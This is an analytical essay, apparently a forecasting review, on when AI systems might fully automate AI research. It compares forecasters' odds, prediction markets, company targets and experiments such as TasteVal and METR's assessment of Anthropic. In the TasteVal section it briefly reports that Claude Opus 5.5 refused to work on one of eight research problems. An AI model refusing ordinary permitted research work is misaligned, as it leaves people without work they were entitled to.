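The figures for "High" in Manifold's *When will an OpenAI model achieve a High risk level* are close to Clark's, but "High" describes an AI that works as a good assistant, which is far short of one that builds its successor. "Critical" is the better comparison, though on most readings it is harder to reach than Clark's event. Metaculus' *Dates that OpenAI reports an AI reached these self-improvement risk levels* (2025) put the median date for "Critical" almost three years after his deadline. The forecast was unsteady even with this larger crowd, since a slightly earlier version of the page, with 42 forecasters, had a median of October 2032, 13 months later than the newer one. Both sets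 of odds predate the advances of 2026.

A company may report crossing a threshold late, or find reasons not to report it, so the odds of a report could be lower than the odds of the event. Forecasters can overestimate this effect. OpenAI raised its risk level for biological and similar weapons to "High" during 2025, though the median respondent in Epoch AI's review had given this only a 30% chance, partly because some thought the company would prefer to play down the danger.

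The Manifold market *When will a Google AI system achieve an "Autonomy level 1"* has a rule very close to the stronger reading of Clark's forecast. Google must report a model that can fully automate AI research and development at a cost competitive with people who use AI tools. The market would be a good test of Clark's claim if Google reported promptly.

The most recent estimate for Google comes from FutureSearch (2026), a company that produces forecasts with AI. In October it gave a 31% chance that Google DeepMind would report crossing one of its two AI research thresholds, one for automating research and one for accelerating it, before the end of 2027. Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon listed both as not reached. A report of acceleration alone could count, so the 31% may include outcomes well short of AI building its own successor.

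AI forecasters have a respectable record, but not one strong enough to make 31% authoritative. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of several comparisons, reports a Brier score of 0.101 for OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and 0.081 for superforecasters. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and what happened, so lower is better. Newer models may have closed this gap. The review also describes a Metaculus tournament in spring 2026 where a system built on a Claude model came 33rd out of 1,130 entrants, though only 33rd of the 54 who took part most.

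FutureSearch's forecast also shows how much can depend on the meaning of one word. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", a goal it had set itself. Even after the announcement, FutureSearch gave only a 43% chance that this met the strict form of the milestone, which requires the system to be autonomous.

Real-money markets have this problem too. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* pays out if OpenAI announces that it has achieved AGI, whatever the company means by the term. An OpenAI model could build its own successor without the company making that announcement, or the company could make the announcement first.

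Traders seem to prefer questions that resolve soon. The Information reported that bets on a new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million in a week. Manifold's *What will be the best OpenAI-Proof Q&A score by Dec 31, 2026?*, about a test of AI research ability, had attracted 15 traders and 13,000 mana by May. That volume is almost 70 times the volume on the question about three cycles of self-improvement, where a trader who expects a date in the 2030s may have to wait years to collect any winnings.

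## AI companies' own targets and expectations

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all spoken publicly about when AI might take over AI research or match human abilities. Most of their statements are targets or expectations. A target is what a company is trying to achieve by a certain date, and an expectation is what it thinks will happen. Neither has to include a probability. A company could sensibly set a target it has only a one-in-three chance of meeting, because an ambitious date helps it organise the work. Clark's 60% is a probability, and he gave it as his own view, not Anthropic's.

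### OpenAI's goals for 2026 and 2028

In an October 2025 livestream, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was "plausible" that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described these as internal goals and said of the dates that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Greenblatt, who quotes the remark in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, found it unclear to what extent OpenAI was making a prediction.

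On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had the research intern. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) defines a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Its agents write research code, monitor training runs and fix problems in the systems that researchers use for experiments. Several teams held regular sessions to help colleagues with such problems, but attendance fell during 2026 and one team stopped holding them. By mid-August the agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour, whereas before June they had worked fewer total hours than people.

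The agents still needed a lot of help. Over the previous six months, people stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Agents did very little high-level planning, and OpenAI says people still set research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue and decide whether to scale up a system.

Critics have mostly objected that OpenAI judged its own result. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the assessment. Fortune (2026) likewise attributes the result to the company's own metrics. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* objects that the figure of 3.1 workdays measures how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers the agents could replace. An agent can run for eight hours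 and produce nothing useful. FutureSearch doubts that the system was autonomous enough to meet the strict form of the goal.

OpenAI's definition of "intern" is reasonable, since interns normally work under direction. The evidence is weaker, because the definition covers tasks that take a few days, on which agents presumably need even more help than on tasks of four to eight hours, and because outsiders cannot check the success rates.

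The 2028 goal is closer to Clark's event. OpenAI wants an automated researcher that can advance AI "under human supervision", so it could meet the goal with people still choosing the direction, which would fall short of research without human involvement. The date is also nine months before Clark's deadline. If his May odds rise evenly through 2028, they reach about 38% by the end of March:

30% + (3/12 × 30%) = 37.5%.

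The same calculation with Greenblatt's odds for parity gives about 22%. If OpenAI thinks it will probably meet its target, it is more optimistic than Clark was in May, though its target may be easier to reach than what Clark was forecasting.

The company also says it will slow or stop development if it cannot make a system safe enough, and over the summer it paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. Such measures may delay the goal less than they appear to. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing power used for experiments on models of that class fell by 59% in the following week, but additional experiments on other models offset about 85% of the drop.

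### Anthropic's prediction of "powerful AI"

Anthropic's best-known forecast is about "powerful AI", a term from its chief executive Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He describes a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can work alone for days or weeks. Its owners could run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei calls this a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

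The company's statements about when to expect such a system vary in strength. Redwood Research collected several of them:

| Where the statement appeared | What it says about powerful AI |
|---|---|
| Amodei's essay | It could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer |
| Anthropic's submission to the White House, March 2025 | It "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" |
| The same submission | It will be built during the current administration, which ends in January 2029 |
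| Anthropic's blog post about the submission | "We expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 |

The blog post attributes its wording to Amodei's essay, but Amodei is much more hesitant there. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a chance of about 50% by early 2027. He wished the company had defined the event more precisely and said what to expect before it.

He takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that could do virtually all AI research without people, at least about as fast as human staff would. It could also do the remote work of almost any single research company, and most office jobs that people can do remotely. He would count the prediction as clearly wrong if AI obviously could do none of this by the start of July 2027.

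In late 2025, Greenblatt put the odds of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%. Meeting that date would require progress far faster than the trend. He compressed the *AI 2027* scenario to 60% of its length and worked back from March 2027. On that schedule, research engineers would have to be nearly three times as productive by June 2026 and five times as productive by September, and AI would have to do all research engineering by December. He expected engineers to be only about 1.75 times as productive by the end of 2026.

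He also considered the objection that his trends were too short to trust. It held that AI could barely work as a software agent 18 months earlier, so another 18 months might be enough to automate engineering. He partly agreed, and gave more weight to very fast progress as a result. But even if AI took over all engineering by the end of 2026, he thought powerful AI by early 2027 would still be less likely than not, since AI might take a long time to gain the last few skills.

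Progress in 2026 was faster than Greenblatt expected. The trend he used projected time horizons of 16 hours at 50% success and three hours at 80% by the end of the year, but a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached both by May. In November, Cotra (2026) estimated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI might be making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, though she considered the figure very uncertain. That would put the company roughly on the schedule Greenblatt had thought very unlikely.

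However, making researchers more productive falls short of powerful AI, which would not need them. In November, Anthropic wrote that its newest model did not seem close to replacing its research staff, but the schedule requires AI to do so by February. The prediction could still come true, and 6% now looks somewhat low. Greenblatt had said in advance that he would raise his odds to about 15% if progress was very fast, with engineers three times as productive by June and AI usually completing tasks of several weeks.

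### Whether Clark is more cautious than his company

Clark's odds are more cautious than Anthropic's 2025 prediction about powerful AI, though he confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly that view. Greenblatt takes "powerful AI" to mean AI that can do AI research without people. On that reading, anyone who gives powerful AI a 50% chance by mid-2027 must give automated AI research at least a 50% chance by then. Clark's May odds imply only a 15% chance by mid-2027, if the probability is spread evenly through the year. Even if his October revision raised the odds for all of 2027 to 50%, the chance by mid-2027 would be 25%.

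The claim about the current administration leads to the same conclusion. Greenblatt thought it implied a chance of perhaps 80% by January 2029, while Clark gave a 60% chance of a less demanding event by almost the same date.

Anthropic's later statements are more hesitant, and beside them Clark is the bolder one. In *When AI builds itself*, published a month after his forecast, Clark and his co-author Marina Favaro describe three possible futures:

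- Progress stalls, perhaps because judgement doesn't improve with more computing power or because chips and energy run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely.
- AI does most of the work of AI development, but people still set the direction and judge the results. The company thinks its evidence points here.
- AI systems design and build their own successors, which it calls plausible.

Clark's event belongs to the third future, so he personally gave better-than-even odds to something his company called only plausible. The positions are compatible because the essay sets no deadline and the second future could lead to the third within a year or two. The essay's timeline of work at Anthropic gives the year in which AI closes the loop as "20XX?".

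The essay also gives a reason for delay that Clark hardly considers in his forecast. When one part of a process speeds up, the slowest remaining part limits the speed of the whole process, a principle known in computing as Amdahl's law. This had already happened at Anthropic, where Claude was producing code faster than people could review it.

By November the company sounded more confident, though it again gave no date. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, quotes a passage in which the company expects Claude to discover ways to get more capability out of the same computing power (compute multipliers) "entirely by itself" as recursive self-improvement approaches.

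### Anthropic's threshold for accelerated progress

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated progress in its safety policy. In a previous version, the company had said only that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. It now says it based the decision on expected future models and the overall rate of progress, not on what it has observed from current models.

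*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that there are two ways to meet the threshold. The first is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling of the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have brought before. Anthropic only has to expect this doubling, but AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of it, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

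Anthropic's announcement concerns the doubling, but replacing the staff is much closer to the event Clark forecasts. The day before the announcement, Anthropic published the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a document on the model's abilities and risks. The company wrote there that the model did not seem close to replacing its researchers. It also judged that Mythos 5.2 alone had not met the threshold, though it was unsure.

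The announcement is evidence that AI research is speeding up, which helps Clark's case. But a company could double its pace of research and still depend on its researchers for every important decision. The announcement includes no claim that AI can build its own successor and no forecast of when it will.

Anthropic's reliance on expectations is defensible. By the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind that progress is already finished, and a company that waits for the result may act too late. Outsiders had also come close to the same conclusion from past data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company had crossed the threshold by July, and Cotra thought in early November that it had already done so. But readers can't check the part of the decision that rests on expectations because,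 as Zinner notes, Anthropic doesn't say which future models it has in mind, how much acceleration it expects or when.

### Google DeepMind and Demis Hassabis

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* sets "critical capability levels" for machine-learning research instead of target dates. It defines these levels as abilities that may bring a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions. The framework groups the research levels with misalignment, in which an AI pursues goals its developers did not intend, and covers misuse by people separately.

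Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon lists the levels for accelerating and automating research as not reached. Google last updated it on 13 October 2026, according to Google DeepMind's *Model cards*. The listing is a judgement about one existing model, so it contradicts neither Clark's forecast for 2028 nor Anthropic's statement about models it has yet to build.

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* in October that he expected AGI within two to three years, which means late 2028 to late 2029. "I'm updating nearer and nearer," he said. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in December 2025 he thought AGI could be five to ten years away, and that in May 2026 he suggested around 2030 or possibly sooner. From December to October, the near end of his range moved about two years earlier and the far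 end about six. The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* notes that news outlets disagree about his previous figures.

Hassabis has a demanding definition of AGI: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes giving a system only the physics known before one of Einstein's discoveries and seeing whether it can make the discovery itself. Accounts differ on which discovery he means. The Free Press Journal names general relativity, while Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) refers to Einstein's work of 1905.

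An AI that could rediscover relativity could presumably also do AI research. If Hassabis thinks such a system has an even chance of arriving by early 2029, his view of automated research is at least close to Clark's. But he gave no probability, and as recently as April he listed serious gaps in existing systems, which he said could not keep learning from experience, lost track of information in long tasks and made basic errors of logic.

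He also no longer runs the laboratory. Since a change announced in August, he has been Alphabet's chief scientist and DeepMind's chairman, so his dates are a well-placed individual's expectation, not a company plan.

### Company forecasts that have come due

Few company forecasts were precise enough to score, and some of those have not yet reached their deadlines.

| Forecast | Made | Due | Result by early December 2026 |
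|---|---|---|---|
| AI writes 90% of code (Amodei) | March 2025 | June to September 2025 | Missed |
| AI may write essentially all code (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | Missed, but he said only "may" |
| Intern-level research assistant (OpenAI) | October 2025 | September 2026 | Met, by OpenAI's own measurements |
| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Open |
| AI better than almost all humans at almost all tasks (Amodei) | January 2025 | January 2027 to January 2028 | Open |
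| Automated AI researcher (OpenAI) | October 2025 | March 2028 | Open |

Amodei's forecast about code is the most useful because other people can check it against a number. When the deadline passed, Greenblatt thought AI was probably writing a majority of the code Anthropic's staff committed, but less than 90%. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the code that went into the company's products and systems. Anthropic says its leaders put the figure at 90% or more if the count includes scripts and experiments. Even by that broader count, and at a company that uses AI more than most, Amodei's forecast may have taken up to 14 months to come true instead of six.

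Clark's colleague correctly predicted the direction of the trend but expected it to move faster than it did. If Clark's forecast is off by a similar amount and the wait is twice as long as he thinks, his median moves from August 2028 to about the end of 2030, close to Greenblatt's date for parity. One colleague's forecast is too little evidence for a correction of that size, but it shows that an insider can identify a trend correctly and still expect it to arrive too soon.

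The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of how much research it can do. In late 2025, when Claude was writing much of the code at Anthropic, staff there reported that it made them only 20% to 40% faster. Amodei could therefore have been exactly right about the code even if AI was not close to replacing a researcher.

Outsiders, by contrast, underestimated the pace of progress over the same period. Greenblatt's extension of METR's trend was about seven months too slow for 2026, and Cotra wrote that the evidence from Anthropic pointed to much earlier dates than most external researchers had projected.

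### What insiders know and what they stand to gain

Company researchers can know much more than the public because they see models months earlier, along with failed experiments and plans for the next training run. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another of the company's co-founders, said that outsiders struggle to judge the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the leading companies. Even with inside access, he said that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research but that it was hard to know by how much.

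Insiders also have a great deal of money at stake. Clark owns more than 200 million shares in Anthropic, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic IPO Filing Shows Customers Paying Over $1M A Year*. In November the company set a price range of $70 to $78 a share, as reported in Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). At the bottom of that range his holding is worth at least

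200 million × $70 = $14 billion.

Nolan (2026) points out in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that the June essay came out as Anthropic, then valued at almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public. A belief that Claude will soon build its own successor could raise that valuation. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads recursive self-improvement as the core of the business plan the company presented to investors.

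Attracting attention is another motive for such statements. Axios called Anthropic's warnings about self-improvement partly "a positioning play" by a company that has built its brand on responsibility. Clark replied that the motivation had always been to "tell the whole story", including the risks. Hassabis, by contrast, acknowledged that he had intended some of his urgent language to make governments, economists and the public take AI more seriously, according to Tom's Guide.

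Not all of these motives favour early dates. Investors may like rapid progress, but they have less reason to like a technology whose makers say it could escape human control. Mowshowitz thought the filing played down the danger and tried to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Clark and Favaro argued in June that the world should have the option of pausing frontier development, and in September Amodei wrote that the industry must slow down. People who only wanted to sell shares would probably not ask for limits on their company's work, although a company near the front could also benefit if everyone slowed down.

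Many insiders also seem to believe what they say. Some left safer careers to work on AI when few people took it seriously, and Clark gave his forecast reluctantly. They could still be biased, because they spend their days with colleagues who also expect rapid progress. Clark and Amodei may be unusual even within Anthropic. In late 2025 Greenblatt knew of nobody else there who expected powerful AI so soon, though he thought many of their colleagues expected it only somewhat later.

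Clark's best answer to such doubts is that he argued mainly from public data. A sceptic can look up nearly all of the benchmark scores he cites, and they don't depend on whether he owns shares. His motives could matter more when he turns the scores into odds, because he relies on his own judgement to do so. Greenblatt, whose income doesn't depend on an AI company's sales, arrived at half Clark's figure from much the same evidence.

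## Experiments and company data on the disputed assumptions

When Clark and Greenblatt published their odds in the spring, nobody had good measurements of how well AI chooses experiments or how much it speeds up a whole company. Researchers have since tried to measure both, and their results help explain why several forecasters switched to earlier dates in the autumn and why some still have doubts.

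### Taste on problems with a score

In April, Greenblatt thought AI was at least several years from having the research taste to use expensive experiments better than the best human researchers do. Clark expected such skills to arrive along with higher benchmark scores. The best evidence for Clark's view is from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which gave AI models and human experts the same eight problems in AI research, including choosing training data and adapting models that somebody else had trained.

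The human or AI under test could only describe experiments. A separate AI agent, the same one for everybody, wrote the code, ran it on a single chip and reported the results, so programming skill gave no advantage. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of chip time. The 24 experts had recently worked at companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and they read up on their field before starting. At least two experts tried each problem, and Jaffe and Sherburn compared the models with the best human attempt.

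Their main measure is how much chip time a person or model needs to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert, so it would need about 17 hours to match what took the expert 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the model could be anywhere from slightly better to far better than the best experts. Its attempts cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a person's. It refused to work on one of the problems, but excluding that problem for everyone hardly changes the result.

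The trend supports early forecasts even more strongly. Since December 2025, the efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. Kokotajlo assumed in his August settings that taste would double with about every eight points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but on TasteVal it has been doubling every 4.6 points.

Other results from the same study fit Greenblatt's later dates better. When Jaffe and Sherburn ignored chip time and looked only at the quality of the final answers, they found no acceleration. The models' scores relative to the expert's score doubled every 14.6 months. The newest models reach a good answer much sooner than their predecessors, but answer quality is improving far more slowly.

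They also asked models to predict the result of an experiment before anyone ran it. The best models were about halfway between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction possible. On the present trend, they would not close 90% of that gap until October 2030. This matters for Greenblatt's argument, because a researcher who can do only one full-scale training run has to know in advance what is likely to work. The models were also worse than the experts at telling a real improvement from luck. The strongest experts began by measuring how much results varied between identical runs and later ignored any gain smaller than that variation, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

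Jaffe and Sherburn had another model check 540 of the AI submissions for new ideas, and it found none with a component that was missing from the published literature. The experts invented nothing either. Of their submissions, 72% combined known techniques, 20% followed an existing recipe and 8% altered a known technique. The test therefore cannot show that AI lacks an inventiveness that people have. It measures skilful recombination, which Clark believes accounts for most progress in AI.

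### Taste without a score

TasteVal gives the researcher a problem and a quick, reliable way to score each attempt. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) removed the score and much of the guidance. They gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked people who had written those papers to grade the results. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables of data is given data unlike what it was built for.

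Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, and additional credit for chips. The reviewers gave one paper 2 out of 6, a rejection, and the other 1 out of 6, a strong rejection.

The agents started well, surveying the literature and proposing hypotheses much like the human researchers' initial ones. But they then tested those hypotheses on small or hand-picked sets of data and dropped them when the first results were disappointing. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that human reviewers later made, and no draft was good enough to accept in about fifteen rounds of the agents' own review. The agents responded by adding caveats to their claims. Both finished with more than half of their thinking budget unused.

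The agents had no such trouble with the engineering. They repaired faulty chip servers and ran hundreds of experiments, and people stepped in only to do things like fix a bug in the agents' software, extend a deadline and ask for clearer writing. Before the trial, nine of 11 collaborators had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not fix.

Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that AI had written the work. The model, Opus 4.8, was also older than the winner on TasteVal, where it was only 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, so a stronger model might have done better here too. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same failures.

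In October 2026, Epoch AI reported another negative result. It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Fable 5 achieved 2%. An agent can measure the gain from a training method, so a missing score cannot explain the failure. Epoch's task required an idea good enough to rival a new human invention, and TasteVal apparently did not.

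Anthropic has tried to observe taste in its own researchers' work, by comparing the direction a researcher took with the one Claude would have taken. In cases that Anthropic had picked because the researcher went wrong, Claude's choice was better 64% of the time. Where the researcher had chosen well, it was better only 20% of the time. If researchers go wrong in a quarter of all cases, Claude's choice is better in

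(0.25 × 64%) + (0.75 × 20%) = 31%

of them. Researchers would have to go wrong about 68% of the time before Claude's choice was better more often than not. The blog post *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* puts Claude ahead in 50% of cases with Opus 4.7 and 60% with the newer Mythos, and concludes that taste is on the way to automation. Those figures presumably come from the cases picked for human error. They are good evidence that Claude's judgement is improving and poor evidence that it has caught up with people's.

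Together, these tests suggest that Greenblatt was too pessimistic about how well models choose experiments when the problem and the score are given. The evidence still supports his pessimism about open questions, but it comes from models that were no longer the best by December.

### Clark's reservation about creativity

Clark kept his May odds for 2027 low because he saw only faint signs of creativity in AI. Much stronger signs appeared in the autumn. In October, OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic problems. Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the central algorithm without human help. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made with AI, followed in November. Mathematicians had been trying to settle that conjecture about prime numbers since 1859.

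These results show the kind of unorthodox insight Clark may have been looking for, like that of AlphaGo's Move 37. They all came after he brought his forecast forward on 12 October.

The usual reply is that mathematics is a special case, because a computer can check a formal proof line by line with very little computation. A model can therefore fail many times and still succeed, as with Greenblatt's easily checked software, but most AI research has no comparable check.

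This explains why mathematics came before AI research. The proofs still took some creativity, because there are far too many possible arguments for a model to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis by trying them blindly. It needs a good sense of which ideas are promising. The proofs don't show whether it can recognise a good idea when nothing confirms that the idea is good. Some of the researchers Field and colleagues interviewed thought this was the hard part, and the agents in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues had this difficulty.

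How easily an idea can be checked also matters. Epoch AI's task had a measurable result, but each attempt required running experiments, so the models could not try thousands of ideas. Some parts of AI research are closer to mathematics, because a faster algorithm or a more efficient program for a chip is easy to verify. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis was the discovery of a faster algorithm. The same ability could speed up that work soon, even if it does little for large training runs.

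Clark's reservation, as he worded it, has therefore largely been met, so he has good reason to give 2027 more than 30%. Greenblatt has less reason to change his odds, because his doubts were about work that is hard to check, and the proofs are the easiest kind to check.

### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

Forecasters also disagree about how much AI speeds up AI research while people still do part of it. Greenblatt and the AI Futures Project both expected a modest speedup in 2026. If the speedup is large, AI will reach the later milestones sooner.

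METR's assessment of Anthropic is the most thorough attempt to measure the effect. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR worked with the company from 12 August to 29 October. It had access to test results for unreleased models and records of computing power, and interviewed about 15 staff. Its main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is about 2x, which applies only to well-specified tasks, and METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3x or 3x.

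This result depends heavily on the unreleased models. With public models alone, as thezvi admits, one could argue that progress jumped once when Mythos appeared and then continued at the old pace. A single jump would be little evidence about 2027, whereas a faster rate would probably continue. Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, and with the internal models included the data no longer look like a single jump.

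Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1x to 2.9x depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4x when other companies' models are included. METR also warned that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast.

AI accounts for part of the acceleration, roughly 80% by METR's estimate. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not among the other causes. The table applies the 80% share to several estimates of the total acceleration. For example, a total of 1.9x is an increase of 0.9, and 80% of that is 0.72, so the acceleration from AI is about 1.7x.

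| Estimate of the total acceleration | Total | With AI's contribution alone |
|---|---|---|
| Low end of METR's range | 1.3x | 1.2x |
| Other companies' models included | 1.4x | 1.3x |
| Anthropic's benchmark index | 1.9x | 1.7x |
| High end of METR's range | 3x | 2.6x |

Greenblatt had expected between 1.15x and 1.3x for 2026, so he would be right if either of the first two rows is correct, but clearly too cautious if the central estimate is. Anthropic cut parts of METR's report, which leaves readers little basis for choosing between the rows. Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in the statement that ETV Bharat reproduced, saying the details would give other companies a roadmap for going faster.

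We still have some reason to trust the central figure. METR's staff had not expected much acceleration, so they were not looking for this result to confirm their forecasts. Anthropic's own analysis was also close to METR's. In August the company said publicly that AI was making research significantly faster but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that, in a private version of its analysis, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and considered it more likely too high than too low. METR used the same private report to calculate a figure of 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators.

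For Clark's event, how AI causes the acceleration matters as much as how large the acceleration is. Staff told METR that AI was mainly assisting researchers, with some signs that work it does alone would soon matter more. In McCandlish's summary, METR found that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training by itself. The assessment therefore strengthens the case for early automation but does not show that any of the final steps has happened.

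### How much faster individual researchers work

Estimates of AI's effect on individual workers differ far more than estimates of its effect on the company.

| Measurement | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| METR experiment, February to June 2025 | Working without AI | 20% slowdown |
| METR experiment, from August 2025 | Working without AI | 1.04x to 1.2x |
| Anthropic staff survey, April 2026 | Working without AI, by their own estimate | 4x |
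| Anthropic staff polls, October 2026 | Working without AI, by their own estimate | About 12x |
| METR pilot, November 2026 | Working with an older model | 1.8x |

Controlled experiments should be the most reliable evidence, because they measure the work instead of asking people how fast they think they are. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain that their second experiment was unreliable, mainly because a growing number of developers refused to do any of their work without AI. One developer quoted by METR (2026) compared going back to working without AI to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber.

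The pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour put off other developers. Becker and colleagues also could not reliably measure the time spent on a task when a developer ran several agents at once. Their estimated speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x is probably low for the tools of the time, which are now well out of date.

The surveys probably err in the other direction. Informal Slack polls of Anthropic staff produced the 12x figure for the company's most capable internal model, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Mythos 5. METR regarded the polls as very weak evidence because people had answered them with little effort. In May, METR (2026) had made a similar complaint about a survey in one of Anthropic's risk reports, objecting to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and citing its own earlier research on how badly calibrated such answers tend to be. METR's first experiment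 found that AI slowed experienced developers down, so a popular tool does not necessarily save time.

A newer design avoids the problem of refusals by giving everyone AI. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of active work to make a training script run faster. Researchers randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x. Nobody in the pilot worked without AI, so it didn't measure the speed-up over working alone. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5 times as fast as they would be alone, for example, Fable 5 would make them 1.5 × 1.8 = 2.7 times as fast. The pilot also tested only one task, on which success is easy to measure.

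The result supports the view that uplift is growing quickly. It fits less well with the lowest estimates, such as the 1.04x that Kokotajlo treated as a lower bound, unless nearly all the benefit came with the newest models. It does not directly support an uplift of 12x.

### Why more code need not mean faster research

Even if Anthropic's staff really were 12 times as productive at some of their work, the company could still be moving at only twice its old pace. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 40 spent writing code, 40 waiting for experiments to run, and 20 deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI makes coding 12 times as fast, the coding takes a little over three days and the whole project takes about 63, so research is 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, the project would still take 60 days.

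When AI makes code quick to write, researchers will also build tools and run checks that they would never have spent a week on before. These are worth less to them on average than the code they would have written anyway, so the volume of code can grow much faster than its value. According to The Decoder, OpenAI reported that the amount of text its models generated per researcher had more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but that measures how much people use AI and is little evidence of how much they discover.

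The Decoder also reports that Anthropic said in June people made only a single-digit percentage of directional decisions. Counting decisions has the same weakness, because a researcher who makes one decision in 20 could still be making the one that determines whether the other 19 were worthwhile.

Anthropic's estimate of how much research Claude leads comes closer to what forecasters want to know. By the company's own reckoning, Claude led under 1% of its research and development work in February 2026 and 26% in August. Kwa's model gives a sense of how much that should matter. If AI takes over 26% of the tasks, the staff can put

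1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

times as much labour into each of the others. His model needs labour to be about 4.5 times as productive for progress to be 1.7 times as fast, so the work Claude leads can account for only a small part of METR's estimate. Most of it would have to come from people working faster with Claude's help, which is also what Anthropic's staff told METR.

The growth of that share has encouraged early forecasts. In a post quoted by thezvi, Benjamin Todd extended Anthropic's data and projected that Claude would lead the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year, a year ahead of Clark's deadline. But two points six months apart fit very different curves. A straight line from 1% to 26% reaches 100% in early 2028. An S-shaped curve through the same points, which rises fastest around the middle and flattens near the top, passes 90%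 as early as February 2027. If the final tasks are much harder than the first, as Kwa assumes, the share could also stall well short of 100%.

AI can lead a piece of work and still need people to help do it, and companies will hand over the easiest work first. The rise from under 1% to 26% is strong evidence that automation is spreading fast through Anthropic, but weaker evidence about the last and hardest part of the work, on which the stronger reading of Clark's forecast depends.

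### From well-specified tasks to messy ones

Almost all the evidence for rapid progress, including the index behind METR's estimate, comes from tasks with a clear measure of success. Greenblatt expects slower progress where results are hard to check. Forecasters who extend benchmark trends to all AI research assume that the difference is small, or at least that it will not grow.

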